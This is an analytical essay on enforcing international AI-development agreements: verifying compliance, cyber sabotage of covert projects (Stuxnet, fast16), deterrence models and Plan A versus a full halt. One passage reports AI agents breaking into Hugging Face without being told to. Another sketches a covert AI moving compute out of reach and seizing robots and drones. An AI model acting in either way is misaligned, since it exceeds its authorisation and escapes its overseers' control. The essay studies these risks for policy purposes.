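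A lead would matter more where the two sides are trying to outwit each other. The sanctioned project's AI might recognise fakes made by the covert project's weaker AI, or combine faint evidence that a weaker system would overlook. It could also help protect inspectors' equipment from attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring methods designed for today's threats would probably fail if a major state operation used the equivalent of 100,000 expert AIs, compared with about 1,000 people today. A better AI could help update the monitoring software, but replacing insecure chips and sensors would take much longer.

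Under Plan A, a country that cheated could test its concealment against the sanctioned project's own systems. If the sanctioned project kept its best detection AI secret to prevent this, other governments would have to take its accusations on trust, and whoever controlled that AI would have unusual power to watch everyone else.

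## Could cyber sabotage disable a covert project?

Once the leader finds a covert project, it still has to stop it. A military strike might do that but would risk war, so cyber sabotage looks like a safer way for the leader to use its lead. The best-documented attack of this kind is Stuxnet, malicious code aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel wrote the code, though neither government has officially confirmed it.

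### A thousand centrifuges

Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors and turned off the alarms that would have warned the operators. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems who analysed the code, concluded that its makers wanted to delay enrichment through gradual damage. An earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, attacked only a third of the centrifuges in a unit. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious.

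The preparation was long and expensive. *A Cyber Disagreement* is a 2014 exchange of letters in which Jon Lindsay and Kello argue over how much cyberattacks have changed international security. Lindsay, the sceptic, notes that the Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, on top of what the intelligence agencies had already spent on staff and equipment. The attackers also needed years of planning and reconnaissance.

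In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, studied the loss using reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors regularly visited the plant. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak in November 2009, so it lost more than a tenth of them. But officials close to the agency said that up to a tenth could break in a normal year. If Stuxnet was responsible, it broke about as many centrifuges in a few months as could otherwise break in a year.

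Albright and colleagues could not prove that the code had caused the centrifuge failures. The speeds written into the code closely matched those of Iran's centrifuges, but nobody outside Iran could confirm that the plant used the equipment the code targeted. Badly made parts were another possible explanation. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

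Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from years to almost nothing. Former CIA director Michael Hayden put it at two to three years, according to the textbook chapter *Strategic Cyber Effects*. Albright and colleagues wrote in February 2011 that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium (reported in Dawn). Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, thought that it had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and suggested that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran.

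These judgements are partly about different things. An attack can destroy centrifuges without reducing the uranium stockpile if the remaining machines work better, and Natanz's production rose in the months when the centrifuges broke. The Cato Institute points out that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet may still have slowed this growth, since nobody knows how fast the stockpile would have grown without it. Albright and colleagues noted that production was still far below what the centrifuges were designed for. A modest delay to the plant's expansion fits the records best. Hayden's estimate is hard to reconcile with them unless Iran would otherwise have expanded very quickly.

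### Why Natanz recovered

The attackers had advantages they might not have against a covert AI project. They knew where the plant was, and inspectors published counts of its centrifuges every few months. If Natanz was the target, they also knew details of its equipment that the inspectors didn't. Iran's security was also poor. According to Lindsay, the operators relied on default passwords and had not fixed some publicly known software flaws.

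The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but this didn't protect them. Albright and colleagues thought employees might have unknowingly carried the code in on a removable drive. That could have taken months, and the attackers would have had little control over the timing.

Iran recovered from Stuxnet because it could replace the centrifuges it lost. The operators had expected centrifuges to break and had designed the plant for quick replacement. Hundreds of new machines soon arrived despite international sanctions, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a newspaper report.

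The need for secrecy also limited the damage. Lindsay argues that the attackers had to make the breakages look like ordinary faults, because the operation would work only if the Iranians didn't know about it. A more destructive attack would have been discovered sooner. Once researchers discovered Stuxnet, Iran got free advice and software fixes from security experts around the world.

### Code that falsified calculations

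In 2026, the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a piece of sabotage code from 2005. It worked indirectly, by introducing small errors into high-precision calculations, including some used for nuclear reactors, dam design and physics simulations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover*. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, quotes a description of possible effects ranging from faulty research results to catastrophic equipment damage.

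Schneier, a security expert, says that the Fast16 code was probably American and that somebody used it against Iran. SecurityWeek reports evidence that the United States may have developed it, including a reference to it among leaked National Security Agency tools. But Botcrawl's *Fast16 Malware Targeted Microsoft Windows Engineering Software Before Stuxnet* says the published technical details don't prove who made it or that it reached any particular site. The code's capabilities seem well established, but we don't know whether it ever set back a weapons program.

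Fast16 is in one way a closer precedent for AI than Stuxnet, because it tampered with calculations, and AI research consists largely of calculations. A team that gets slightly wrong results may abandon a good idea or spend months on a bad one, and may never suspect sabotage. The team could protect itself by repeating important calculations on separate machines, though this would take more computing time.

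### What a covert AI project could restore

An AI project can copy its most valuable product. If attackers delete a half-trained model, its developers can go back to a saved version, provided they keep one where the attackers can't reach it. The setback is then roughly

lost time = time since the last clean copy + time to clean the systems + time to repair equipment

The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that work stops during cleaning and repairs.

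| Attack | Months since last clean copy | Months to clean systems | Months to repair equipment | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the current model, but not the saved copies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoils training for six months before anyone notices | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Damages the site's cooling or power supply | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The hidden attack does the most harm because it spoils every copy made before the developers discover it. If attackers managed one such attack every two years, the project would lose a third of its time, and 14 years of work would take 21. But later attacks might fail, because after discovering the first one the developers would probably keep older copies, check their results more often and let fewer people near the machines.

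Chips are much harder to restore. Iran replaced its centrifuges within months, but a covert project would struggle to replace lost chips if an agreement controlled the supply. In the earlier illustration, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents needs 14 years. If it permanently lost the same share of its chips at the start as Natanz lost of its centrifuges, it would need about 11 months more under the square-root rule. Losing half of them would add almost six years. However, chips normally shut down automatically when they overheat, so destroying large numbers of them through software would probably be difficult.

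A covert project would also be harder to reach than Natanz. Its managers have a reason to cut it off from outside networks, since any connection might reveal it. If they divide the chips among many sites, an attack on one leaves the others running, though the links between sites give attackers more ways in. Attackers who didn't know the location could try code that spreads widely but activates only on its target. But Stuxnet spread beyond Iran, and code aimed at common AI software could harm many lawful users.

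An attack may also make the leader lose track of a covert project it had been monitoring. If the project's government realises that somebody has found the site, it may move the chips and arrest the people it suspects of talking. Before attacking, the leader has to weigh the months it might gain against the risk of having to find the project again.

Sabotage could even make the covert AI more dangerous. An attack meant to weaken the AI might also change its behaviour in ways that its developers don't understand. If results are disappointing, the developers might cut safety work to make up for lost time. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, but both matter if the leader's main fear is that the project will lose control of its AI.

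### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because each can destroy the other in return.

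Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to disable any government's project to race toward superintelligence. If the government loses control of its AI, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Since rivals can disable the project fairly easily, the government should expect to fail and so may not try. Superintelligence would then arrive later, without anyone having to negotiate a long treaty. They think this situation already exists by default, but that governments need to maintain it.

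Rivals would have a range of responses, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder:

| Step | What the rival government does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' communications and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the model, secretly spoils its training or makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deletes code or launches cyberattacks on data centers or power plants |
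| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centers or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

Protecting a large project against all of this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centers can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data center could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Its owners would still have to worry about spies, hackers and sabotage during construction.

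But they have in mind an enormous project that rivals can see from space. A government running a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could spread it across several smaller underground sites, which is easier than burying the world's largest supercomputer. Rivals can't threaten a project they don't know about. They could still threaten in advance to punish any covert project they discover, but that works only if the government running the project expects to get caught.

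### Objections to the sabotage threat

Barnett and Scher have similar doubts about visibility. They think a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if countries can see and interfere with one another's projects. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. They also point out that AI companies' security would have to be good enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet poor enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage their work.

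*Superintelligence Strategy* partly addresses the first concern. A government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and AI inspectors could check sites without revealing the sites' secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would help in the far future, when AI development may need less compute or fewer central facilities. But inspectors would still have to know which buildings to enter, so this reply works better for declared projects than for covert ones.

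It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, and a data center that serves ordinary customers can look much like one that trains a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing cyberattacks a fairly well-defined technical problem, but they count setting thresholds and signalling intentions among the "wicked problems", which have no clear criterion for success. They want governments to agree on the steps of the escalation ladder in advance and to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI.

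If an international agreement banned all undeclared training above a certain size, governments wouldn't have to decide whether a hidden project is ambitious enough to be a threat. They would still disagree about how much evidence justifies an attack and how severe the attack should be.

Barnett and Scher's other main concern is escalation, and they think such a standoff would carry a high risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks would let governments avoid missile strikes, and that some would leave few visible signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, so a physical attack would kill fewer people.

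Secrecy makes an attack less provocative, but it weakens the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues say every side must know that its rivals are ready to attack. Lindsay argues that most cyberweapons are useless for making threats, because revealing the flaw a weapon exploits lets the target fix it. A government could make a general threat and keep the details secret, but its rival might think it was bluffing. Even a small demonstration could make the weapon unusable afterward.

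Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which gives saboteurs cover. For the same reason, a government whose training run failed because of its own engineers' mistake might blame a foreign attack and retaliate. Lucas Kello, Lindsay's opponent in the exchange, warns that a country could also mistake a foreign spy's code in its systems for the start of an attack. Spying is the lowest step on the escalation ladder, but the victim may not be able to tell whether the intruder plans to go further.

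### What AI attackers can do in 2026

Much of the relevant experience with cyberweapons predates capable AI, and AI agents can now carry out serious attacks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that large numbers of AI agents could attack a real company, not just a test network.

However, Hugging Face is very different from a covert AI project. Its business depends on an internet connection, so the agents' success is weak evidence that they could find and enter an isolated site, do lasting damage and stay hidden for months. Nobody had told them to attack the company, which also raises a doubt about using such agents for sabotage at all, because a government that wants to stop one covert project needs an AI that attacks only that project.

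A high score on a test of hacking skill shows that an AI has some of the skills needed to sabotage a covert project, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of success. Researchers who build a practice network usually make sure there is some way to break into it. They often leave out human defenders, and the AI loses nothing by setting off an alarm or trying again. Against a covert project, a single alarm could end the operation. If the site is isolated, the attackers may never be able to learn whether their code arrived or correct its mistakes.

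In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, two Chinese models were only four to seven months behind, which suggests that a lead in hacking skill may be short. A covert project could download an open-weight model and run it offline to defend its own systems.

### When both sides have AI

A large lead should help the leader find flaws in a covert project's software. In the earlier model of a system with 100 flaws, if the leader finds 90 and the covert project finds only 18, the leader can expect to know of about 74 flaws that the covert project doesn't. If the covert project also finds 90, that number falls to nine.

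An attacker who can reach the system may need only one flaw, but without that access even 74 are useless. Sabotage succeeds only if the attacker locates the site, gets into its systems and does lasting damage. If, for illustration, the chances of these steps are 50, 20 and 50 percent, each given success in the steps before it, the overall chance is 5 percent. An AI certain to do lasting damage once inside would raise it only to 10 percent. A better AI may also help with the other steps, but isolation and good security can keep those chances low even when the defender's AI is weaker.

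In a study of Stuxnet's costs and benefits, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argues that attackers have less of an advantage against physical infrastructure than against information networks. The skill of the organisations involved also matters a great deal. An AI project includes both kinds of target, since its models are information and its chips and power supply are equipment. The models are easier to attack but also easier to restore from copies. Slayton wrote before AI agents could do much of the work of a skilled team, so preparing an attack may now be quicker and cheaper than it was for Stuxnet.

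Under Plan A, a covert project could also use the lawful projects' systems to check its software before an attack. The leader could keep its best hacking tools to itself, but the attacker would probably be only somewhat better than the covert project's defensive AI. A sanctioned project that shared nothing would have a larger advantage.

Defending against sabotage would use some of the covert project's scarce chips, but possibly not many. Setting aside 5 percent of them for defence would delay the project by about four months, as would setting aside the same share for safety research. Strict isolation might cause a longer delay, because it slows collaboration between sites and prevents researchers from using outside services. Even unsuccessful sabotage could therefore delay a project by making its managers more cautious.

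### Attacks on the sanctioned project

A government that blames the leader for sabotage could attack the sanctioned project in return. It would find the targets easily because the agreement requires lawful data centers to be declared, while the government's own covert sites would remain hidden. Better AI would help the leader protect its software, but would do much less to protect a power line or a cooling plant from a missile.

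Iran's experience after Stuxnet suggests that a weaker country can still respond to a cyberattack. In 2012, code called Shamoon disabled tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Many experts blamed Iran. American prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacking the websites of dozens of American financial companies between 2011 and 2013. We don't know that either campaign was revenge for Stuxnet, and neither was nearly as grave as a war.

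The harm retaliation would do to lawful projects depends partly on how concentrated their compute is. In *AI 2040*, lawful projects have about 120,000 times the covert project's compute by 2034. If they lost nine tenths of it, they would still have about 12,000 times as much, so the covert project could hardly catch up by attacking data centers. The attacks would still do enormous economic damage, because people would by then depend on those data centers for much besides AI research. A joint project that kept its compute at a few sites could also lose its research lead.

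Retaliation might extend beyond AI. The top step of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder includes threats to targets unrelated to AI, and the covert project's government could make the same threats. Kello adds that private hackers may join a conflict and push it beyond what either government intended. He cites the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, during which Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause.

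However, a government might not retaliate. Kello suggests that fear of retaliation may be one reason countries have held back from more destructive cyberattacks, and a covert project's government would have the same fear. To persuade other countries that its response was justified, it would also have to admit to the project, or at least explain what it had lost. It might prefer to repair the damage quietly and continue.

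The sanctioned project could also attract sabotage, even if it attacked no one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable any project that might give one country a monopoly on superintelligence, and a sanctioned project far ahead of everyone else could look like such a project. Governments that share control of it would have less reason to attack it. But a government that doubted that it really shared control might start preparing sabotage as soon as the lead became large, even if it had no AI project of its own to defend.

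## How much detection does a leading project still need?

Sabotage, like any other response to a covert project, helps only if it comes in time. Arms-control negotiators call a treaty effectively verifiable if a country can detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) credits this definition to Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator.

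Inspectors can miss some violations and still meet this standard. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that American officials in the 1970s already asked only whether they could detect significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted to catch smaller violations too, because it thought letting them pass did political damage. In practice the two standards were close. Nitze told the Senate that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force without giving some sign of it.

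A lead lowers the standard that detection has to meet, because a violation has to be larger before it matters and the leader has longer to respond. In a partial precedent, the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to cut their deployed nuclear warheads under a treaty with no verification rules of its own. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's, so a Russian violation would give it no reason to build more. But he also thought neither country wanted to cheat, and nobody could assume that about a government that hides an AI project.

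The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* warns that weak verification does the most harm when people don't realise it is weak, because they then neglect other ways of protecting themselves. A government that trusted its lead too much could neglect other protections in the same way.

### Eight months or eighteen

An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty in 1989, as Gan reports it, separated collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. All of these take time. If D is the delay before the leader detects a secret advance and ℓ is the further delay before it responds, the leader is still ahead when it responds only if

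D + ℓ < T

where T is the catch-up time, which shrinks during a pause if the rival keeps getting new chips. If the agreed pause ends before the response would come, the time left in the pause replaces D + ℓ, because the leader restarts anyway.

Suppose inspectors take six months to find a secret advance. In one case, governments respond two months later, so the total delay is eight months. In the other, they argue about the evidence for a year before responding, so the total is 18 months. The last two rows of the table use the catch-up times worked out earlier for a covert project with 1/200 of the leader's research compute and no new chips.

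| Rival | Catch-up time in months | Response after 8 months | Response after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower, cheating from the first day | 12 | In time | Too late |
| Gan's follower, cheating after one year | 8.6 | Barely in time | Too late |
| Gan's follower, cheating after two years | 5.7 | Too late | Too late |
| Covert project that learns easily from the leader | 20 | In time | In time, by two months |
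| Covert project that learns nothing from the leader | 72 | In time | In time |

The lead matters here because inspectors and governments that would be far too slow against Gan's follower are fast enough against a project with few chips. But no response is fast enough once someone has stolen the leader's model, and even a response that takes less time than T may come too late to prevent an attack with a pathogen.

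### Gan's agreement game

Even if there is enough time to respond, governments may refuse to sign the agreement or decide to break it. Gan analyses these choices as a game between two countries, each of which can pause or advance.

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
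| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These values assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over advanced AI is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A race is therefore worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 to each country. Gan says he had no evidence to guide his values for survival and control.

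Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance, and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring changes this by making a secret advance risky. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let q be the chance of being caught in time. Obeying the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

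2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q)

which means that q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

The chance of being caught depends on how good the monitoring is and how long it has to work. If inspectors would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months, then

q = 1 − e^(−mw)

and deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month. Inspectors this slow would take an average of 31 months to uncover a secret advance, yet they would be good enough to deter one. Doubling the window halves the monitoring needed.

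Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Gan assumes that it lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Monitoring at that rate can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

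### Why deterrence is not safety

In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a rational government from cheating, because it would gain only 0.7 if undetected and lose 1.5 if caught.

The monitoring needed to deter a government depends on what that government wants and believes, and it may be too little to keep others safe if somebody cheats anyway. To hold a cheater's chance of success to 5 percent with a 12-month window, inspectors would need 0.25 findings a month, almost eight times as many as deterrence requires. In Gan's example, neither country would accept that much monitoring. The most they would both accept catches a breakout that starts on the first day only 49 percent of the time.

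A longer lead narrows the difference. The next table applies Gan's formula to the same rivals, assuming an immediate response once inspectors find the project.

| Rival | Window in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Chance of catching it in time with 0.056 findings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower after 18.9 months of the pause | 6.9 | 0.056 | 32% |
| Gan's follower on the first day | 12 | 0.032 | 49% |
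| Covert project that learns easily from the leader | 20 | 0.019 | 67% |
| Covert project that learns nothing from the leader | 72 | 0.005 | 98% |

The bottom row is the most favorable case for the argument that a large lead makes covert rival projects harmless. In that case, very modest monitoring deters the covert project, and somewhat better monitoring would almost certainly catch it.

But the table assumes that inspectors find a small hidden project as easily as a large one. The chance of detection depends on m multiplied by w, so a window six times as long brings no benefit if the project is also six times as hard to find. If the same monitoring budget produced only a tenth as many findings, the chance of catching the project in the bottom row would fall from 98 to 33 percent, barely enough to deter it, and the chance in the row above would fall to about 11 percent.

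The 32 percent figure also depends on what a government believes. If an overconfident government puts the risk of catastrophe after its own breakout at 10 percent instead of 20, it values success at 3.7 and will obey only if the chance of being caught is at least 44 percent. A system designed to deter an average government may not reach that level.

The number of governments that might try matters too. If ten countries each had an independent 5 percent chance of cheating, and each attempt had a 68 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 29 percent.

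Even catching a cheater in time doesn't make anyone safe in Gan's game. The leader responds by restarting its own program, which denies the cheater its advantage, as Nitze's standard requires. But the covert project is still running, the agreement is over, and both countries are in a race with an assumed 40 percent chance of catastrophe. To be safe, the leader would have to neutralize the covert project, not just keep ahead of it.

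### How long an agreement could last

In Gan's main case, the follower's window shrinks to 6.9 months by month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. After that, the two countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring. At month 24, the agreement would be worth 0.70 to each country after monitoring costs, less than the 1.0 each would get from a race.

| Change to the main case | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
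|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Half as much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion | 2.5 |

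Matched safety research makes pausing together less dangerous. Gan assumes that it cuts the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, based on the proportional reduction in his simulations. This raises the value of the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and lets the countries pay for more monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months. The countries also have to verify the safety research, but it still helps as long as verifying it adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

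Halving the cost of monitoring protects nearly the whole pause. After month 31.8, a rival advancing in secret could no longer overtake the leader before its scheduled restart.

The dates depend heavily on the assumed payoffs and monitoring cost. They also depend on Gan's assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If this response time shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4. The length of the takeoff matters much less. Doubling it to 36 months moves the main date only to month 19.1.

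All of these dates would be too early for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. But if a covert project got no new chips, its window would not shrink, so there would be no such deadline for deterring it. For a long agreement, controlling the chip supply may therefore be more useful than searching faster for hidden sites. Chip controls would still leave a deadline for deterring a leader that cheats with chips it already has.

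### What happens after detection

The analysis so far assumes that the leader responds whenever it finds a violation in time. In "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that negotiators neglect this response. Detection deters a government only if it expects to lose more from the response than it gains by cheating. But the evidence may be ambiguous, and the violator will deny cheating or make accusations of its own. The injured country's leaders may also prefer not to admit that the agreement has failed, since they would then have to do something expensive or dangerous.

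American critics of arms control made a similar complaint in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Woolf, many analysts thought the United States lacked the military means or political will to respond to Soviet violations, however closely it watched. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* also says that responding effectively to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification.

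Nitze had defended the INF Treaty as effectively verifiable. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, as agreed, and American officials became aware of a problem with Russia's conduct some time after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) describes the dispute that followed. The Obama administration raised its concerns in meetings from 2013, and Russia denied any violation. In 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's special commission. By 2018 it had publicly identified the missile at issue, and the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

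Withdrawal came six years after the first complaint, which is as long as the whole window in the most favourable case above. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* points out that part of the difficulty was that Washington withheld details to protect its intelligence sources, which made the charge easier to deny. A sanctioned project that used secret AI tools to find a covert site would have the same problem.

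The delay came from more than weakness. American diplomats were trying to save the treaty, and the new missile did not overturn the nuclear balance. Governments might act much faster against a project they thought could kill everyone, but a large lead would again give them a defensible reason to wait.

SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass, argues that verification deters militarily significant secret violations. Krass did not think it deterred governments from exploiting unclear rules or stretching limits a little to see how the other side would react. The Heritage Foundation's more pessimistic *The Verification Issue* argues that the Soviet Union committed significant violations even though it knew it might be caught. One of its examples is the SS-25, a missile that Washington said broke the SALT II treaty.

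The best-known Soviet violation, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, fits Krass's account quite well. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A building that size could not have stayed secret, so the Soviets must have expected to argue about it. A government could do the same with AI, for instance by training forbidden models in a data center and claiming that the data center only serves customers.

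### A leader that hesitates

It can be sensible to wait when the evidence is weak. Gan leaves false alarms out of his model, but his payoffs suggest how sure a leader should be. Suppose that restarting on a false alarm destroys a working agreement and starts a race, which costs the leader 1.5. Failing to respond to a real breakout costs it 0.4, the difference between racing and waiting. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, restarting is better only if

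0.4p > 1.5(1 − p)

so p must be above 79 percent. In the earlier example of a search through a million buildings, a site that images and electricity records both flagged had a 31 percent chance of being real. The leader should not restart on that evidence. A search of staff and financial records raised the chance to 95 percent, which would be enough. The most useful thing about a long lead may be that it gives inspectors time to get from the first figure to the second.

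But a cheater can take advantage of a cautious leader. If the leader responds to only some of its timely findings, deterrence requires at least a 32 percent chance that it will both detect the cheating in time and respond. In Gan's example, even the best monitoring that both countries would accept gives only a 49 percent chance of detection on the first day, so a potential cheater must expect the leader to act on at least 65 percent of timely findings. With a 72-month window and the same monitoring, about a third would be enough. A large lead can therefore make up for a good deal of hesitation, provided that it doesn't make the leader more hesitant. A leader that is years ahead can repeatedly wait another month for better evidence, and its rivals will notice if it always waits.

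Fear of a race can also stop a leader from responding to cheating. In the game, restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. If the leader thought that a race carried more than a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, it would prefer to wait and let the cheater win. Gan finds this problem in his simulations, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. There, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

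Lower risk doesn't solve the problem either. When full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader is willing to restart from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. Governments must fear a race enough to pay for monitoring and still be willing to start one.

This difficulty arises because restarting is the only response in Gan's game. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition very worried about superintelligence could suppress projects outside its agreement, starting with sanctions and disrupting the projects if necessary. A government that expects a covert AI to cause a catastrophe has a stronger reason to attack it, which makes the threat more credible. But fear of war could hold the leader back just as fear of a race does.

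Governments could try to prevent hesitation by agreeing on a response in advance, as Baruch wanted with his automatic punishments. But an automatic response to every site with a 31 percent chance of being real would be wrong about seven times out of ten. The agreement would therefore have to specify how strong the evidence must be, and somebody would have to judge whether each case met that standard. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States was then the only country that formally assessed whether others were keeping their arms-control commitments.

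## Is a leader that keeps advancing safer than a general halt?

However slowly a covert project works, it will eventually catch up with a leader that stops advancing, but it will never overtake one that advances at least as fast as the project's own research. By the earlier estimate, a covert project with few chips that learns nothing from the leader would catch up with a halted leader in about six years. But Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that progress can resume without a catastrophe.

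Daniel Kokotajlo used this argument to defend Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026. He said that under Plan A, governments can adjust the speed of the lawful projects to stay ahead of any covert one. But he would still hold the lawful projects back a good deal, because a covert project would probably be stealing much of its progress from them.

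Falling behind a covert project is dangerous only if the project can use its AI to cause harm. How much harm it can cause depends partly on what else exists in the world.

### A hundred thousand hidden chips

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for shutting down frontier AI development altogether. In the discussion under the project's announcement of *AI 2040*, a reader asked why governments with the political will for Plan A couldn't simply dismantle the chip industry. They would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, and the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and disperse the engineers. The reader expected that rebuilding all this and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

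One Plan A author replied that this variant of Plan S was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips gains little strategic advantage because everyone else has far more compute. The author then imagined a world without a chip industry in 2040, where talks about restarting AI are making no progress and a covert project has improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 since 2030. That project is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years.

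Even a slow project can become dangerous if nobody else is advancing. The tenfold to hundredfold gain over ten years in this example requires growth of only 26 to 58 percent a year, while Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of about threefold a year.

The reader answered that most chips break after about five years of use, and that a covert project couldn't replace them. If a fifth of its remaining chips failed each year, about 11 percent would be left after ten years, and under the square-root rule its research would run at a third of its original speed. But under Plan A, the project might replace its chips by diverting a small share of the vast lawful supply.

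A covert AI would also have less to seize in a halted world. The reader argued that under Plan A, it could plan how to move a few percent of the world's compute out of reach of an attack, then connect itself to existing robots and drones. In a world without a chip industry, its owners would first have to build robots, factories and more chips, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. The reader acknowledged that this protection fails if a superintelligence can build decisive weapons in a basement. The protection also does little against a pathogen, and a halted world would lack a better AI to help defend against one.

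The reader guessed that spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of discovering a covert project. The reader also doubted that the United States or China would try to cheat, because governments that had destroyed their own chip industries would plainly be serious about enforcement. Another commenter objected that each country would still gain power by secretly building stronger AI than the agreement allowed, no matter how dangerous both thought AI was.

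Gan's game suggests that both answers could be right, depending on how much governments fear a catastrophe. A country's payoff is 3.2 for a successful breakout that carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and 2.5 for pausing together. With the other payoffs unchanged, the breakout becomes less attractive than the pause once the country thinks the risk is above 34 percent, even if nobody would ever catch it. Moderate fear isn't enough to keep a country in the pause, and a new government may be less afraid than the one that signed the agreement.

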